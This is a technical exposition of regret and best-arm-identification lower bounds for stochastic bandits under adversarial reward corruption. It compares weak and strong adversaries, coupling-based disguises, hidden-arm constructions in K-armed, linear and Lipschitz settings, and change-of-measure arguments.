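With σ = 1, a maximal coupling alters only 4% of the rewards, but it moves each of them by about 2.5 on average. Because every move is downward, the average size of the change per round is still 0.1. The maximal coupling therefore minimizes both the number of altered rounds and the total size of the changes, while shifting every reward by 0.1 minimizes only the total size, since it alters every round.

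However, the shift has an advantage if the budget must hold on every run. It uses exactly 0.1 per round, so 100 units always last 1,000 rounds. The maximal coupling uses the same amount on average, but in large, irregular amounts. *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) points out that percentile matching is also optimal when the cost is any strictly convex function of the change, such as its square. Since all disguises that only lower rewards have the same average cost, percentile matching has the smallest variance among them.

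The regret an adversary can cause also depends on whether the budget limits the total size of the changes or the number of altered rounds. Suppose the arms in the example have Gaussian rewards with σ = 1 and the same means as before. Lowering arm 1's mean from 0.6 to 0.4 uses 0.2 units of a size budget per round, so 100 units last 500 rounds, and the regrets on A and B over those rounds sum to at least 500 × 0.1 = 50. Under a count budget, the adversary alters about 8% of rounds on average, so an allowance of 100 altered rounds lasts about 1,255 rounds on average, and the regrets sum to about 125. For small gaps and a budget of C, the regrets sum to C/2 under a size budget and about 1.25σC under a count budget.

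When rewards lie between 0 and 1, a lower bound for a count budget also holds for a size budget, because corrupting a reward changes it by at most 1. With Gaussian rewards, an adversary can move a single reward by much more than 1, so the bound does not automatically hold for a size budget.

### Disguising two arms at once

Only the largest change in a round counts, so a weak adversary can use less corruption by changing two arms in the same round. The relevant coupling is then between whole lists of rewards, one entry per arm. Suppose the two arms' rewards on A are independent within a round. Arm 1 then gives 1 and arm 2 gives 0 in 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of rounds. If the adversary swaps the two rewards in one third of those rounds, arm 1's reported mean falls from 0.6 to 0.5 and arm 2's rises from 0.5 to 0.6. This takes an average corruption of 0.1 per round. The learner sees only one arm's reward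 per round, so it can't tell that the changes occur together.

The table compares four disguises for C = 100 and gives the average number of rounds the budget lasts under each. In the first, third and fourth rows, the second instance is the mirror image of A, with means 0.5 and 0.6.

| Change on A | Second instance | Cost per round | Rounds | Regret on the worse instance, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
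| Turn every 1 into 0 on both arms | altered in the same way | 0.8 | 125 | 6 |
| Lower arm 1 to 0.4 | means 0.4 and 0.5, clean | 0.2 | 500 | 25 |
| Swap until the means are 0.5 and 0.6 | clean | 0.1 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Swap until both means are 0.55 | altered in the same way | 0.05 | 2,000 | 100 |

The two rows with swaps give C/2 and C, the same as the one-sided and symmetric designs with noiseless rewards. Noise therefore doesn't increase the corruption needed for the disguise, provided the adversary chooses the coupling well. Lowering only arm 1 takes twice as much corruption as the one-sided swap, but it is simpler to describe and works when the adversary has access to only one arm.

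### From an average cost to a hard cap

Over 500 rounds, the disguise of arm 1 stays within its corruption budget of 100 only on average, like the random swap of noiseless rewards. If the budget is a hard cap, the adversary must stop early on some runs, and the proof must account for those runs.

The lower-bound proof in *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* compares two interactions. In the ideal one, the adversary makes every change needed to disguise the reward distribution, regardless of the budget C. In the real one, it does the same until a change would take its total corruption above C, then leaves that reward and all later ones unchanged. Both interactions use the same clean rewards and the same randomness for the learner and the adversary.

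Until the adversary stops, the learner sees the same rewards in both interactions and so takes the same actions. If the ideal total stays within C, the adversary never stops and the two interactions agree to the end. They can differ only on runs where the ideal total exceeds C. On those runs, the real regret over n rounds can be lower than the ideal regret by at most nΔ. Therefore

real regret ≥ ideal regret − nΔ × P(ideal total > C).

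In the example, the ideal regret on A and the regret on B sum to n × 0.1. Markov's inequality, which holds for any quantity that is never negative, bounds the probability that the budget runs out by the average total divided by C. Over 125 rounds the average total is 25, so the probability is at most 1/4. A Chernoff bound also uses the fact that the total is a sum of independent zeros and ones. If such a sum has average m, it reaches (1 + λ)m with probability at most exp(−λ²m/3) for λ between 0 and 1. The table gives the results for several lengths.

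| Method | Rounds | Average total | Probability of running out | Regret on the worse instance, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov | 125 | 25 | at most 0.25 | 4.7 |
| Markov | 250 | 50 | at most 0.5 | 6.3 |
| Chernoff | 400 | 80 | at most 0.19 | 16.2 |
| Exact binomial probability | 400 | 80 | about 0.006 | 19.9 |

Using Markov's inequality with a failure probability of 1/4 therefore loses about three quarters of the regret that the adversary can cause in 400 rounds, but it requires only the average total corruption. In the proof for generalized linear bandits, the rewards can be unbounded, and the adversary corrupts them only when the learner pulls the best arm, so the total corruption depends on the learner's choices. The proof sets the gap so that the average total corruption is C/4. The ideal regret is at least TΔ/2, and applying Markov's inequality subtracts at most TΔ/4, which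 leaves at least TΔ/4. Sharper tail bounds would improve the constant but not the order of the result.

A more careful comparison removes almost all of the loss. Suppose the learner plays B with the same coin tosses as on A and receives the rewards that the ideal adversary on A would report. These are clean rewards for B, because the disguise gives arm 1 the same distribution it has on B. The learner then takes the same action on both instances in every round through the one in which the adversary stops. In each of these rounds, that action has a gap of 0.1 on one of the two instances. On every run, the two regrets therefore sum to at least 0.1 times the index of the stopping round.

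With C = 100, the adversary stops at the 101st change its disguise requires, which comes on average in round 505. If the horizon is well beyond that, the regrets sum to at least 50.5 on average, so one of them is at least 25, as in the simple calculation with average corruption. The same holds for any one-sided design with a fixed average corruption c per round. The changes required up to and including the stopping round total more than C, so by Wald's identity the stopping round is on average later than C/c. In a symmetric design, the agreement ends as soon as either adversary exhausts its budget, so the result is slightly lower.

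### Identifying the best arm

A learner's goal may be to name the best arm after T pulls, regardless of the reward it collects on the way. *Probabilistic Sequential Shrinking* (Zhong, Cheung and Tan, 2021) studies this problem under a weak adversary with a size budget, and its lower bound uses the coupling from the example. The first instance has Bernoulli arms in decreasing order of mean, with a gap Δ between arms 1 and 2. The adversary turns each 1 from arm 1 into 0 with probability 2Δ divided by arm 1's mean, so that its reported mean is Δ below arm 2's. For means of 0.6 and 0.5, this probability is 0.2/0.6 = 1/3. In the second instance, which is uncorrupted, arm 1's true mean is Δ below arm 2's. All other arms have lower means than these two, so arm 2 is best and the gap is again Δ.

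The average cost is 2Δ per round, and the adversary has a budget of

C = 1 + (1 + λ) × 2ΔT,

where λ between 0 and 1 sets the safety margin. It stops when less than one unit remains, and the extra 1 in the budget allows for this. As long as the budget lasts, the learner sees the same rewards on both instances and names the same arm. It can therefore be right on both only if the budget runs out, which by the Chernoff bound has probability at most exp(−2λ²ΔT/3). Consequently, on one of the instances the learner names a wrong arm with probability at least

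½ × [1 − exp(−2λ²ΔT/3)].

With Δ = 0.1, T = 400 and C = 100, λ is about 0.24 and the probability of error is at least 0.39. Multiplying both the horizon and the average corruption by ten, at the same λ, raises this lower bound to 0.5, to six decimal places. Unlike regret, the probability of error doesn't grow with the length of the disguise, so the corruption budget has to cover the entire horizon. A learner that saw even a modest stretch of clean rewards at the end could use them to identify the right arm.

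If the corruption per round, C/T, exceeds 2Δ, no algorithm can therefore name the best arm with a probability that approaches 1 as T grows. Zhong and colleagues give an algorithm that pulls the remaining candidates at random and discards the worst at the end of each phase. With a single phase, its success probability approaches 1 exponentially fast as long as C/T is below Δ/8. For a gap of Δ = 0.1, identification is possible when corruption is below 0.0125 units per round and impossible when it is above 0.2.

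A disguise that needs less corruption narrows this range. The adversary can swap rewards on both an instance and its mirror image until arms 1 and 2 have the same mean, which takes only Δ/2 of corruption per round on each. The same argument then rules out reliable identification when corruption exceeds 0.05 units per round, so the upper and lower thresholds differ by a factor of 4 instead of 16.

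The adversary needs a much smaller corruption budget against a learner with a predictable schedule. Successive halving, a standard algorithm for this problem, pulls each remaining arm a fixed number of times per phase and then discards the worse half. A weak adversary that knows the schedule can limit the disguise to the first-phase rounds in which the learner will pull arm 1. With L arms, there are about T/(L log₂ L) such rounds, or one round in 160 for L = 32. Zhong and colleagues show that a budget of (1 + λ)2ΔT/(L log₂ L) is then enough to make the algorithm fail with probability at least 1/2 when T is large. The coupling and the amount of corruption per altered pull are the same as before. In every setting they simulated with budgets of this size, the randomized version of successive halving identified the best arm more often than the original.

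### Rare rewards are cheap to hide

To hide a reward of 1 that occurs with probability p, the adversary needs only p units of corruption per round on average. With C = 100 and p = 0.01, it can erase every success for about 10,000 rounds. But erasing the successes lowers the arm's mean by only p, which conceals only a small gap, so the longer concealment does not by itself increase the regret in a two-instance construction. The regrets on the two instances sum to at most about C/2 for any p. For the regret to be larger, each wrong pull must lose much more reward than the amount of corruption used to hide it.

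In an example from *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits*, one arm has a known mean of 1/2. The other gives 1 with a small probability p and 0 otherwise, so each pull of it loses 1/2 − p on average. The adversary, whose corruption budget is C, erases every 1 from the bad arm for the first C/(4p) rounds, rounded down. The expected total corruption is then at most C/4, so by Markov's inequality the budget suffices with probability at least 3/4. With C = 100 and p = 0.01, this covers 2,500 rounds. If the learner pulls the bad arm in all of them, the adversary erases about 25 successes, and the learner's regret is 2,500 × 0.49 = 1,225, more than twelve times the budget.

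The bound concerns the paper's own algorithm, HCW-GLB-OMD, with particular settings, and the proof shows that this algorithm keeps pulling a bad arm that only ever shows 0. The algorithm is optimistic, meaning that it pulls the arm whose highest plausible mean is largest. It estimates the bad arm's score, which the logistic function converts into a mean between 0 and 1. The estimate starts at 0, which corresponds to a mean of 1/2, and each observed 0 lowers it. But the logistic function is nearly flat for very negative scores, so the algorithm learns very little about the score from each further 0. It also gives each observation less weight to limit the effect of corruption. Its range of plausible scores therefore narrows so slowly that it still includes scores above 0 after C/(4p) rounds. Any such score would make the bad arm better than the known one, so the algorithm pulls it again.

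A simpler learner would avoid most of this loss. Suppose it is given C = 100 and gets only zeros from 250 pulls of the uncertain arm. At most 100 of these can be erased successes, so the clean average is at most 0.4. An arm with a mean of at least 1/2 would produce an average this low about once in a thousand times. The learner can therefore switch permanently to the known arm, with a regret of about 250 × 0.49 ≈ 123, which is of the same order as C and hardly depends on p. It remains open whether any algorithm can avoid the dependence on p in generalized linear bandits as a whole.

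## Hiding the best action among many

With two arms, the constructions so far force a regret of at most about C, the adversary's corruption budget. With K arms, a strong adversary, whose budget counts only changes to rewards that the learner sees, can force regret proportional to KC. It hides one good arm among K − 1 bad ones and corrupts the reward only when the learner pulls the good one.

### The least-pulled arm

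A reference run for counting pulls has K = 10 arms and n = 500 rounds, and every arm always gives a reward of 0. For any learner, the expected numbers of pulls of the ten arms sum to 500, so the learner pulls some arm j at most 50 times in expectation.

Now suppose arm j's true reward is always 1 and every other arm's is always 0. Whenever the learner pulls arm j, a strong adversary with C = 100 replaces the 1 with a 0. Until the budget runs out, the learner sees only zeros, so with the same coin tosses it pulls the same arms as in the reference run. By Markov's inequality, it pulls arm j more than 100 times with probability at most 50/100. So with probability at least 1/2, the adversary can erase every 1 and the learner pulls arms with a gap of 1 in at least 400 rounds. Its expected regret is at least 1/2 × 400 = 200, twice the budget.

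For general K and C, let N be the number of times the learner pulls arm j in the reference run. The regret is at least n − N on runs where N is at most C, so

expected regret ≥ n × P(N ≤ C) − n/K.

Setting n = KC/2 makes the expected number of pulls at most C/2 and the probability at least 1/2, which gives a bound of KC/4 − C/2. This bound exceeds C when there are more than six arms. With two arms it is zero, and the swap from the earlier section gives a much better bound.

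The two-instance lemma extends to this case with K instances, one for each possible good arm. The learner sees the same zeros in all of them. In any round, the arm it pulls is wrong on K − 1 instances and requires corruption on only one, the instance where that arm is good. Over n rounds, the corruption needed across all K instances adds up to n, so a budget of C on each instance can cover about KC rounds.

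In this example, Markov's inequality gives less than half of the regret that a direct count gives. On the instance where arm j is good, the learner first sees a 1 at its 101st pull of j. If the learner reaches 101 pulls of another arm i before it reaches 101 pulls of j in the reference run, it wastes at least 101 pulls on i on the instance where j is good. Each of the 45 pairs of arms therefore adds at least 101 to the total regret over the ten instances, so the average is at least 45 × 101/10 = 454.5. This requires a horizon of at least 1,010 rounds. The bound is exact for this adversary, because a learner can try the arms in random order, pulling each one 101 times and ending the search when it sees a 1. It then wastes 4.5 × 101 pulls on average on every instance.

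### What the disguise costs a weak adversary

A weak adversary could show the learner the same zeros, but it would use one unit of corruption in every round, whether or not the learner pulled arm j. Over 500 rounds it would use 500 units, while a strong adversary needs at most 50 on average. With a budget of 100, the weak adversary has to stop after 100 rounds. The learner's regret grows by at most 1 per round, so hiding the arm this way causes a regret of at most 100.

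Suppose the learner pulls arms uniformly at random until one returns a 1, then stays with that arm. Against the weak adversary, it wastes 90 pulls on average in the first 100 rounds and 9 more before it next pulls the good arm, for a regret of 99. Against the strong adversary, it needs 101 pulls of the good arm, which take 1,010 rounds on average, and its regret is 909. Other attacks would easily defeat this learner, so the comparison applies only to this way of hiding the good arm.

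The weak adversary cannot save corruption by erasing the good arm's reward in only some rounds, because each round it leaves uncorrupted gives this learner a 1-in-10 chance of seeing the 1. After 20 such rounds, the probability that the learner has not seen it is only about 12%. Randomness protects this learner, whereas a weak adversary can predict the pulls of a deterministic one. The lower bound of order KC therefore holds for deterministic learners under either adversary.

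Showing that weak corruption is less harmful also requires a learner whose regret under every weak attack is of order C, without the factor K. Wang and colleagues credit such a bound partly to Gupta and colleagues, but elsewhere in the same paper they give the corruption term of that algorithm as K times the budget, as do Di and Gu. The conclusion holds regardless of this attribution, because it also follows from Zimmert and Seldin's bound on corrupted regret. That bound contains the square root of C times K log(T)/Δ, which is at most half the sum of C and K log(T)/Δ. Converting to clean regret adds at most 2C. Clean regret is therefore at most a constant multiple of C, with no factor K, plus a term that does not involve corruption.

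### Counting arms after the run

Wang and colleagues prove their KC bound by counting arms after the run, whereas the argument above averages pulls beforehand. In their instances, the good arm gives a reward of ε and the others give 0, without noise. A strong adversary can hide the good arm for C/ε pulls. After (C/ε) × K/2 rounds, at least half of the arms have been pulled at most C/ε times each, because there were too few rounds to pull more of them more often. If the good arm is one of these, the learner has seen no reward from it, and its regret is at least (K/2 − 1)C. With ten arms and a corruption budget of 100, this bound is 400.

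This is twice the figure of 200 because the proof chooses the good arm based on which arms the learner neglected. This is valid for a deterministic learner, whose neglected arms are known in advance. But a randomised learner may neglect different arms on different runs, and the instance must not depend on its future coin tosses. Drawing the good arm uniformly at random fixes this. The good arm is then among the neglected arms with probability at least 1/2, so the average regret is at least 200, which is still of order KC but with half the constant.

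The reward ε cancels, as the gap did with two arms, so a smaller ε only requires a longer horizon. When the horizon is too short for the adversary to use its whole budget, the same construction makes regret linear in T. With 100 arms and 10,000 rounds, some arm gets at most 100 pulls on average, so an adversary with a budget of 200, or 2% of the rounds, can force expected regret of at least 4,900.

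The matching upper bound comes from successive elimination with wider margins, an algorithm that Lykouris and colleagues introduced for weak corruption. It pulls every remaining arm in turn and discards an arm once its average reward falls below the highest by more than a margin. After N pulls of each arm, this margin is twice the sum of a noise term of order √(log(T)/N) and a corruption term C/N, which is the most that a corruption budget of C can shift an average of N rewards. The learner doesn't know which arm the adversary is attacking, so it must allow for the full budget on every arm, even though the adversary has only C to divide among all of them. The wider margin adds about C/Δ pulls of an arm with gap Δ. Each of these pulls adds Δ to the regret, so the arm adds a multiple of C, and all K arms together add a multiple of KC.

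Lykouris and colleagues bounded the corruption term by the sum of C/Δ over the worse arms. Wang and colleagues remove the division by Δ with a tighter count of the pulls needed to discard an arm. Because the algorithm follows a deterministic schedule, even a weak adversary can force the factor of K in its regret, so a better analysis couldn't remove that factor.

They also state a lower bound that adds KC to the classical logarithmic regret, the sum of log(T)/Δ over the worse arms. The formal version divides by log T and lets T go to infinity. If C stays fixed, KC/log T tends to zero, leaving the classical bound with half its constant. The evidence for the corruption term is the hidden-arm construction, which holds at finite horizons.

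### Linear bandits

In a linear bandit with d dimensions, an action's mean reward is the inner product of that action with an unknown parameter vector θ, so each pull can carry information about many actions. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Bogunovic, Losalka et al., 2020) proves that a strong adversary can nevertheless force regret of order dC, even if the learner knows the corruption budget C.

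Their actions are the d standard basis vectors, each with a single coordinate equal to 1 and the rest 0. The reward of action i is then the i-th coordinate of θ, and one action's reward reveals nothing about another's. On instance i, θ is itself the i-th basis vector, so action i gives 1 and the others give 0. The problem is now a bandit with d arms, and the adversary erases the good action's reward whenever the learner pulls it. After about dC/2 rounds, at least half of the actions have had fewer than C pulls. If the good action is one of them, the learner's regret is of order dC. The theorem states this for an instance on which it happens with probability at least 1/2, the figure that drawing the good action at random gives. (The paper also has an example for an unknown budget, built from the learner's behaviour on clean data.)

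The construction depends on the choice of actions. Suppose d = 100 and the learner can also pull any vector that puts equal weight on half of the coordinates, scaled to length 1. Such a vector gives a reward of about 0.14 if the good coordinate is in its half and 0 otherwise. If the learner picks halves at random, the adversary must erase 0.14 in about half of the rounds, so a budget of 100 lasts about 1,400 rounds. With random basis vectors, the budget would last about 10,000 rounds. Once the erasing stops, around seven well-chosen halves are enough to find the good coordinate. The factor d therefore arises because each basis vector tests only one coordinate. For a richer set of actions, a bound of order dC would need a different construction.

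Bogunovic and colleagues proved an upper bound for an elimination algorithm under strong corruption, with a corruption term of order d^(3/2) × C × log T, and expected that the power of d could be lowered. Di and Gu report that He and colleagues reached the dC rate in 2022 with an algorithm that gives each observation less weight the more uncertain the learner is about the chosen action's reward. This settled the case of a fixed θ, up to logarithmic factors.

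In an adversarial linear bandit, an adversary chooses θ and can change it every round. The lower bound also holds in this setting, since a fixed θ is a special case. Di and Gu assume that the actions do not all lie in one hyperplane. The d basis vectors do, so they add an all-zeros action, which gives a reward of 0 on every instance and is of no use to the learner.

The best earlier guarantee for this problem, by Liu and colleagues, was of order √(d³T) + dC. The corruption term was already of the right order, but the first term was √d times larger than the best rate without corruption. With d = 100 and a million rounds, √(d³T) is a million, so the guarantee was no better than losing 1 in every round. Di and Gu later reduced the first term to d√T, which is 100,000 in this example. These figures leave out constants and logarithms. For a finite set of K actions, their bound is √(dT log K) +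 dC.

The CRW-FTRL algorithm avoids dividing a reward by the probability of the pull, the step that lets a strong adversary amplify its corruption. It assigns each action a number, called a radius, that limits how much corrupted rewards can shift the action's estimated value. The radii never decrease during play, and a bonus tied to them in the rule for choosing probabilities offsets the remaining bias. For an infinite set of actions, the algorithm uses a fine grid whose size is exponential in d, so the d√T + dC rate is proved, but the algorithm is not yet computationally efficient. The learner must also know C.

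### Hiding the clues

For weak adversaries in linear bandits, Liu and colleagues find that the unavoidable corruption term is of order √d times the budget C. The hidden basis vector construction gives regret of only order C, whatever the dimension, because a weak adversary can keep the vector hidden for only C rounds.

Di and Gu trace the lower bound with √d to work by Lattimore and colleagues on linear models that are slightly wrong in every round. In a construction of this type, the adversary corrupts the other actions' rewards instead of the best action's, removing the weak evidence they give about which action is best.

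The construction uses k actions whose coordinates are random signs divided by √d, so each has length 1. The inner product of two of them is an average of d random signs. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far such an average strays from zero, there is a choice of signs for which every inner product is at most

η = 2√(ln(k)/d)

in absolute value. On instance i, θ equals action i, so action i gives 1 and every other action gives at most η. In every round, the weak adversary sets the rewards of all actions except i to 0. The largest change is at most η, so the budget lasts at least C/η rounds. Until the learner tries action i itself, it sees only zeros and has to search blindly.

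With d = 10,000, k = 3,600 and C = 100, η is about 0.057 and the budget lasts about 1,700 rounds. Even a learner that never repeats an action tries fewer than half of the 3,600 in that time, so when i is drawn at random, it misses the good action with probability above 1/2. If it does, each round adds at least 0.94 to its regret, so the expected regret is more than 800, eight times the budget. In general, the regret is of order C/η, or C√d up to a logarithmic factor. Adding actions prolongs the search but raises η only through ln k, so the adversary can use far more actions than dimensions.

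Liu and colleagues match this rate with randomised algorithms for both fixed and changing θ. Randomisation works because a weak adversary must choose its corruption before the algorithm draws an action. Dividing by a small probability amplifies the corruption in an estimate, but only with that same probability, so the amplification cancels on average. Together with Di and Gu's result, this gives linear bandits the same worst-case rates for changing rewards as for fixed rewards, under both kinds of corruption.

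| Problem, budget known | Corruption term, weak adversary | Corruption term, strong adversary |
|---|---|---|
| K arms | C | KC |
| Linear, d dimensions | √d × C | dC |

The table entries omit constants and logarithms, and each gives the worst case over instances. In the linear row, the two columns have different worst-case action sets. When the actions are just the basis vectors, the separation is a factor of d, as it is for d ordinary arms.

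### Choosing the number of arms

So far the problem has fixed K or d. In a Lipschitz bandit the arms form a continuum, and whoever proves the bound chooses how many hiding places to use. Let the arms be the points of the unit cube in d dimensions, and measure distance by the largest coordinate difference. The mean rewards of two arms may differ by at most the distance between them. Without this condition, a single good arm could be anywhere in the cube, and the learner would have no chance of finding it.

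The construction divides the cube into K = 1/ε^d cells of width ε and treats each cell as one arm. On instance i, the mean reward is zero outside cell i and rises inside it to a peak of ε/2 at the centre, the highest value the Lipschitz condition allows. Whenever the learner pulls an arm in cell i, a strong adversary lowers the reward to 0, using at most ε/2 of corruption per pull.

Narrow cells give the adversary more hiding places, and low peaks cost less to erase. However, the learner also loses less by missing a low peak. The least-pulled cell gets at most T/K = Tε^d pulls on average, so hiding it for the whole horizon takes an expected corruption of at most Tε^(d+1)/2. Markov's inequality needs this to be at most C/2, which gives

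ε = (C/T)^(1/(d+1)).

The learner loses ε/2 in nearly every round with probability at least 1/2, so its expected regret is about Tε/4. Substituting ε gives a regret of order

C^(1/(d+1)) × T^(d/(d+1)).

This also equals KC, because K = 1/ε^d. The table shows the bounds for other cell widths, with d = 1, a million rounds and C = 100. They come from the same inequality as for ten arms, multiplied by the height of the peak.

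| Width ε | Cells | Height of peak | Rounds used | Expected regret, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.05 | 10,000 | 200 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.005 | 1,000,000 | 2,450 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.0005 | 1,000,000 | 497 |

With wide cells, hiding is guaranteed for only 10,000 rounds, and the regret is 200, the same as with ten ordinary arms. With very narrow cells, the adversary uses little of its budget to hide the least-pulled cell, at most 0.5 units on average. But the peak is then so low that a learner that never finds it loses only 500 in total.

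*Robust Lipschitz Bandits to Adversarial Corruptions* uses the same peaks and the same ε, and gets the same rate by counting neglected cells after the run. Its proof counts a loss of ε for each wrong round, but the peak has height ε/2, so the learner loses only ε/2. Correcting this changes the constant but not the rate.

The theorem there is stated for the zooming dimension, which measures how quickly the number of small balls needed to cover the near-optimal arms grows as the balls shrink. It can be much smaller than d when the reward function has a single sharp peak. Here the peak shrinks as T grows, so the whole cube is near-optimal at every scale coarser than ε, and the zooming dimension counts as d. If the peak's height were fixed, the zooming dimension would be zero. The lower bound therefore holds for a reward function that depends on T, and does not describe how regret grows on a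 fixed function.

For a known budget, the paper's Robust Zooming algorithm attains the rate up to logarithmic factors. Like successive elimination, it adds C/n to the margin of error of an arm with n pulls. It activates a new arm only where the margins of existing arms don't cover the space. Its regret also includes the usual corruption-free term, of order T^((d+1)/(d+2)). The corruption term is larger when C exceeds T^(1/(d+2)), which is 100, or 0.01% of the horizon, for d = 1 and a million rounds.

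The paper proves a lower bound of order C against a weak adversary. The peaks give no more than this because the height of the peak cancels and the number of cells has no effect. For a known budget, the paper's best upper bound is the one for strong adversaries, which applies because the weak count of corruption is always at least as large as the strong count. In the example with C = 100, the true corruption term for a weak adversary could therefore lie between about 100 and 10,000. The separation between weak and strong adversaries that holds for K arms and for linear bandits remains unproved for Lipschitz bandits.

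## Change of measure when the disguise is incomplete

In the constructions so far, the learner's feedback has exactly the same distribution on every instance until the adversary's corruption budget runs out. An adversary may instead leave a small difference between the distributions, and it must do so when regret counts corrupted rewards. The learner can then eventually tell the instances apart, so a lower bound proof has to show how long this takes. It does this with a change of measure, which uses the divergence between the feedback distributions on two instances to limit how differently the learner can behave on them.

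The running example has two Bernoulli arms with means 0.55 and 0.45 on instance A and the reverse on B. On both instances the adversary moves the means towards 0.5, so the learner observes a gap g smaller than the true gap of 0.1.

### The divergence between two histories

A history lists the arms the learner pulled and the rewards it saw. Its probability on A is a product with two factors per round: the probability that the learner pulls that arm given the earlier rounds, and the probability of the reward under the arm's observed law. On B the learner applies the same rule to the same history, so its factors are the same and cancel in the ratio:

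ln [P_A(history) / P_B(history)] = Σₜ ln [p_A(rₜ | aₜ) / p_B(rₜ | aₜ)].

Now take the expectation under A. In a round where the learner pulls arm a, the expected logarithm is the KL divergence between that arm's observed laws on A and B, written KL(a). Summing over rounds adds KL(a) once for every pull of a, so

KL(P_A, P_B) = Σₐ E_A[N(a)] × KL(a),

where N(a) is the number of pulls of arm a. This is the divergence decomposition. *Explore First, Exploit Next* (2016) derives it from the chain rule for KL divergence and finds the Bernoulli case already in earlier proofs by Auer and colleagues.

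The learner controls the pull counts and the adversary controls KL(a). Corruption therefore enters the argument only by shrinking the divergence per pull. For Bernoulli means of 1/2 + g/2 and 1/2 − g/2, this divergence is

g × ln[(1 + g)/(1 − g)] ≈ 2g².

The divergence per pull is the same for both arms, so every learner gathers evidence at the same rate. Without corruption, g is 0.1 and 100 pulls give a divergence of about 2. If the adversary reduces g to 0.01, the learner needs 10,000 pulls for the same divergence. If the adversary reduces g to zero, the divergence stays at zero and the environments are exactly indistinguishable, as in the earlier constructions.

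The decomposition assumes that each arm has the same observed law in every round. An adversary that reacts to the past breaks this assumption, and the chain rule then takes over, in the form that *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) gives for adaptive transcripts:

KL(P_A, P_B) = Σₜ E_A[KL between the two laws of round t's feedback, given the history so far].

For example, suppose arm 2 has mean 0.5 on both instances, while arm 1 has mean 0.55 on A and 0.45 on B. A strong adversary makes arm 1 look the same on both for its first 100 pulls and then stops. Arm 1's observed rewards don't follow a single law, but the chain rule still gives a total divergence of 0.0201 × E_A[max(N(1) − 100, 0)]. If the adversary also reacts to things the learner can't see, such as the clean rewards, the conditional laws average over them. Many proofs need only an upper bound, such as nκ over n rounds when the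 divergence of each round is at most κ for every history.

KL divergence is infinite when a reward that can occur on A cannot occur on B. In the noiseless instances with rewards of 1 and 0, a single uncorrupted reward makes it infinite. Partial disguises therefore need noise, either in the clean rewards or in the adversary's random choices.

### From a small divergence to wrong pulls

The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality turns a divergence into a probability of error. For any event E and any distributions P and Q,

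P(E) + Q(not E) ≥ ½ exp(−KL(P, Q)).

If E is the event that a test decides for Q, the left side is the sum of the test's two error probabilities. The proof in *Information Theoretic Minimax Lower Bounds* has four steps and uses the densities p and q of P and Q.

1. Every outcome contributes p or q to the left side, so the left side is at least ∫ min(p, q).
2. Because ∫ max(p, q) is at most 2, ∫ min(p, q) is at least half the product of the two integrals.
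3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this product is at least (∫ √(pq))², since the smaller density times the larger is always pq.
4. By Jensen's inequality, (∫ √(pq))² is at least exp(−KL(P, Q)).

The smallest possible sum of the two errors is 1 minus the total variation distance, so other upper bounds on that distance also give lower bounds on the sum. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) lists this form of the inequality with Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the total variation distance by √(KL/2), and a sharper form of Bretagnolle and Huber's, which bounds it by √(1 − exp(−KL)). *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) raises the constant ½ to exp(−1/e), or about 0.69. The table gives the resulting lower bounds on the sum of the two errors.

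| KL divergence | Pinsker | 1 − √(1 − exp(−KL)) | ½ exp(−KL) | 0.69 exp(−KL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 5 | none | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.005 |

Pinsker's inequality gives the best of these bounds when the divergence is small, but its bound is vacuous once the divergence reaches 2. The other bounds stay positive for any finite divergence, which matters in proofs where the divergence grows with log T.

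The step to regret follows the two-instance lemma. Suppose again that every action has a gap of at least Δ on A or on B, and let E be the event that in round t the learner takes an action whose gap on A is at least Δ. If E doesn't happen, the action has a gap of at least Δ on B. The two expected losses in round t therefore sum to at least Δ × [P_A(E) + P_B(not E)], and over n rounds

regret on A + regret on B ≥ nΔ × (1 − TV),

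where TV is the total variation distance between the two histories. With a perfect disguise TV is zero and the bound is nΔ, as in the lemma. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality would give only half of that, because its constant is ½ even when the divergence is zero.

Whether the adversary gains from an incomplete disguise depends on which rewards define the regret. In the running example, a weak adversary uses an average of (0.1 − g)/2 units of corruption per round. The figures in the table are for C = 100 and come from whichever inequality gives the largest value.

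| Observed gap g | Rounds | KL divergence | Clean regret on the worse instance, at least | Corrupted regret on the worse instance, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.005 | 2,105 | 0.11 | 81 | 4.1 |
| 0.01 | 2,222 | 0.44 | 59 | 5.9 |
| 0.02 | 2,500 | 2.0 | 12 | 2.3 |

For clean regret, complete disguise gives the best bound. Leaving an observed gap of 0.01 makes the budget last 11% longer, but it also gives the learner evidence that reduces the factor 1 − TV in the proof by almost half. For corrupted regret, the best observed gap is close to 1/(2√n), where n is the number of rounds.

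### Shrinking the gap in a linear bandit

The simplest version of the gap-shrinking lower bound in *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits* has two actions, −1 and 1, and an unknown sign σ. Action a has mean loss aσΔ/2, so the better action is −σ and the gap is Δ. The learner sees a loss of −1 or 1.

1. It chooses the number of rounds m as the smaller of T and 2C/Δ, rounded down.
2. In each of these rounds it replaces Δ/2 by ε = 1/(8√m), so the mean loss of action a becomes aσε and the observed gap is 2ε = 1/(4√m).
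3. It leaves all later rounds alone.

The theorem assumes that C is at least 1/Δ and T at least 1/Δ². These conditions make ε at most Δ/8, so the adversary always narrows the gap. Each round uses Δ/2 − ε of the budget, for a total of at most mΔ/2, which is at most C.

The corruption stays within budget on every run because the paper measures it by changes in the mean loss. An adversary that had to alter the realized losses would flip a sign with probability (Δ/2 − ε)/2, and each flip would change the loss by 2. The average corruption would be the same, but the total would vary between runs, so the proof would need the stopping argument for hard caps.

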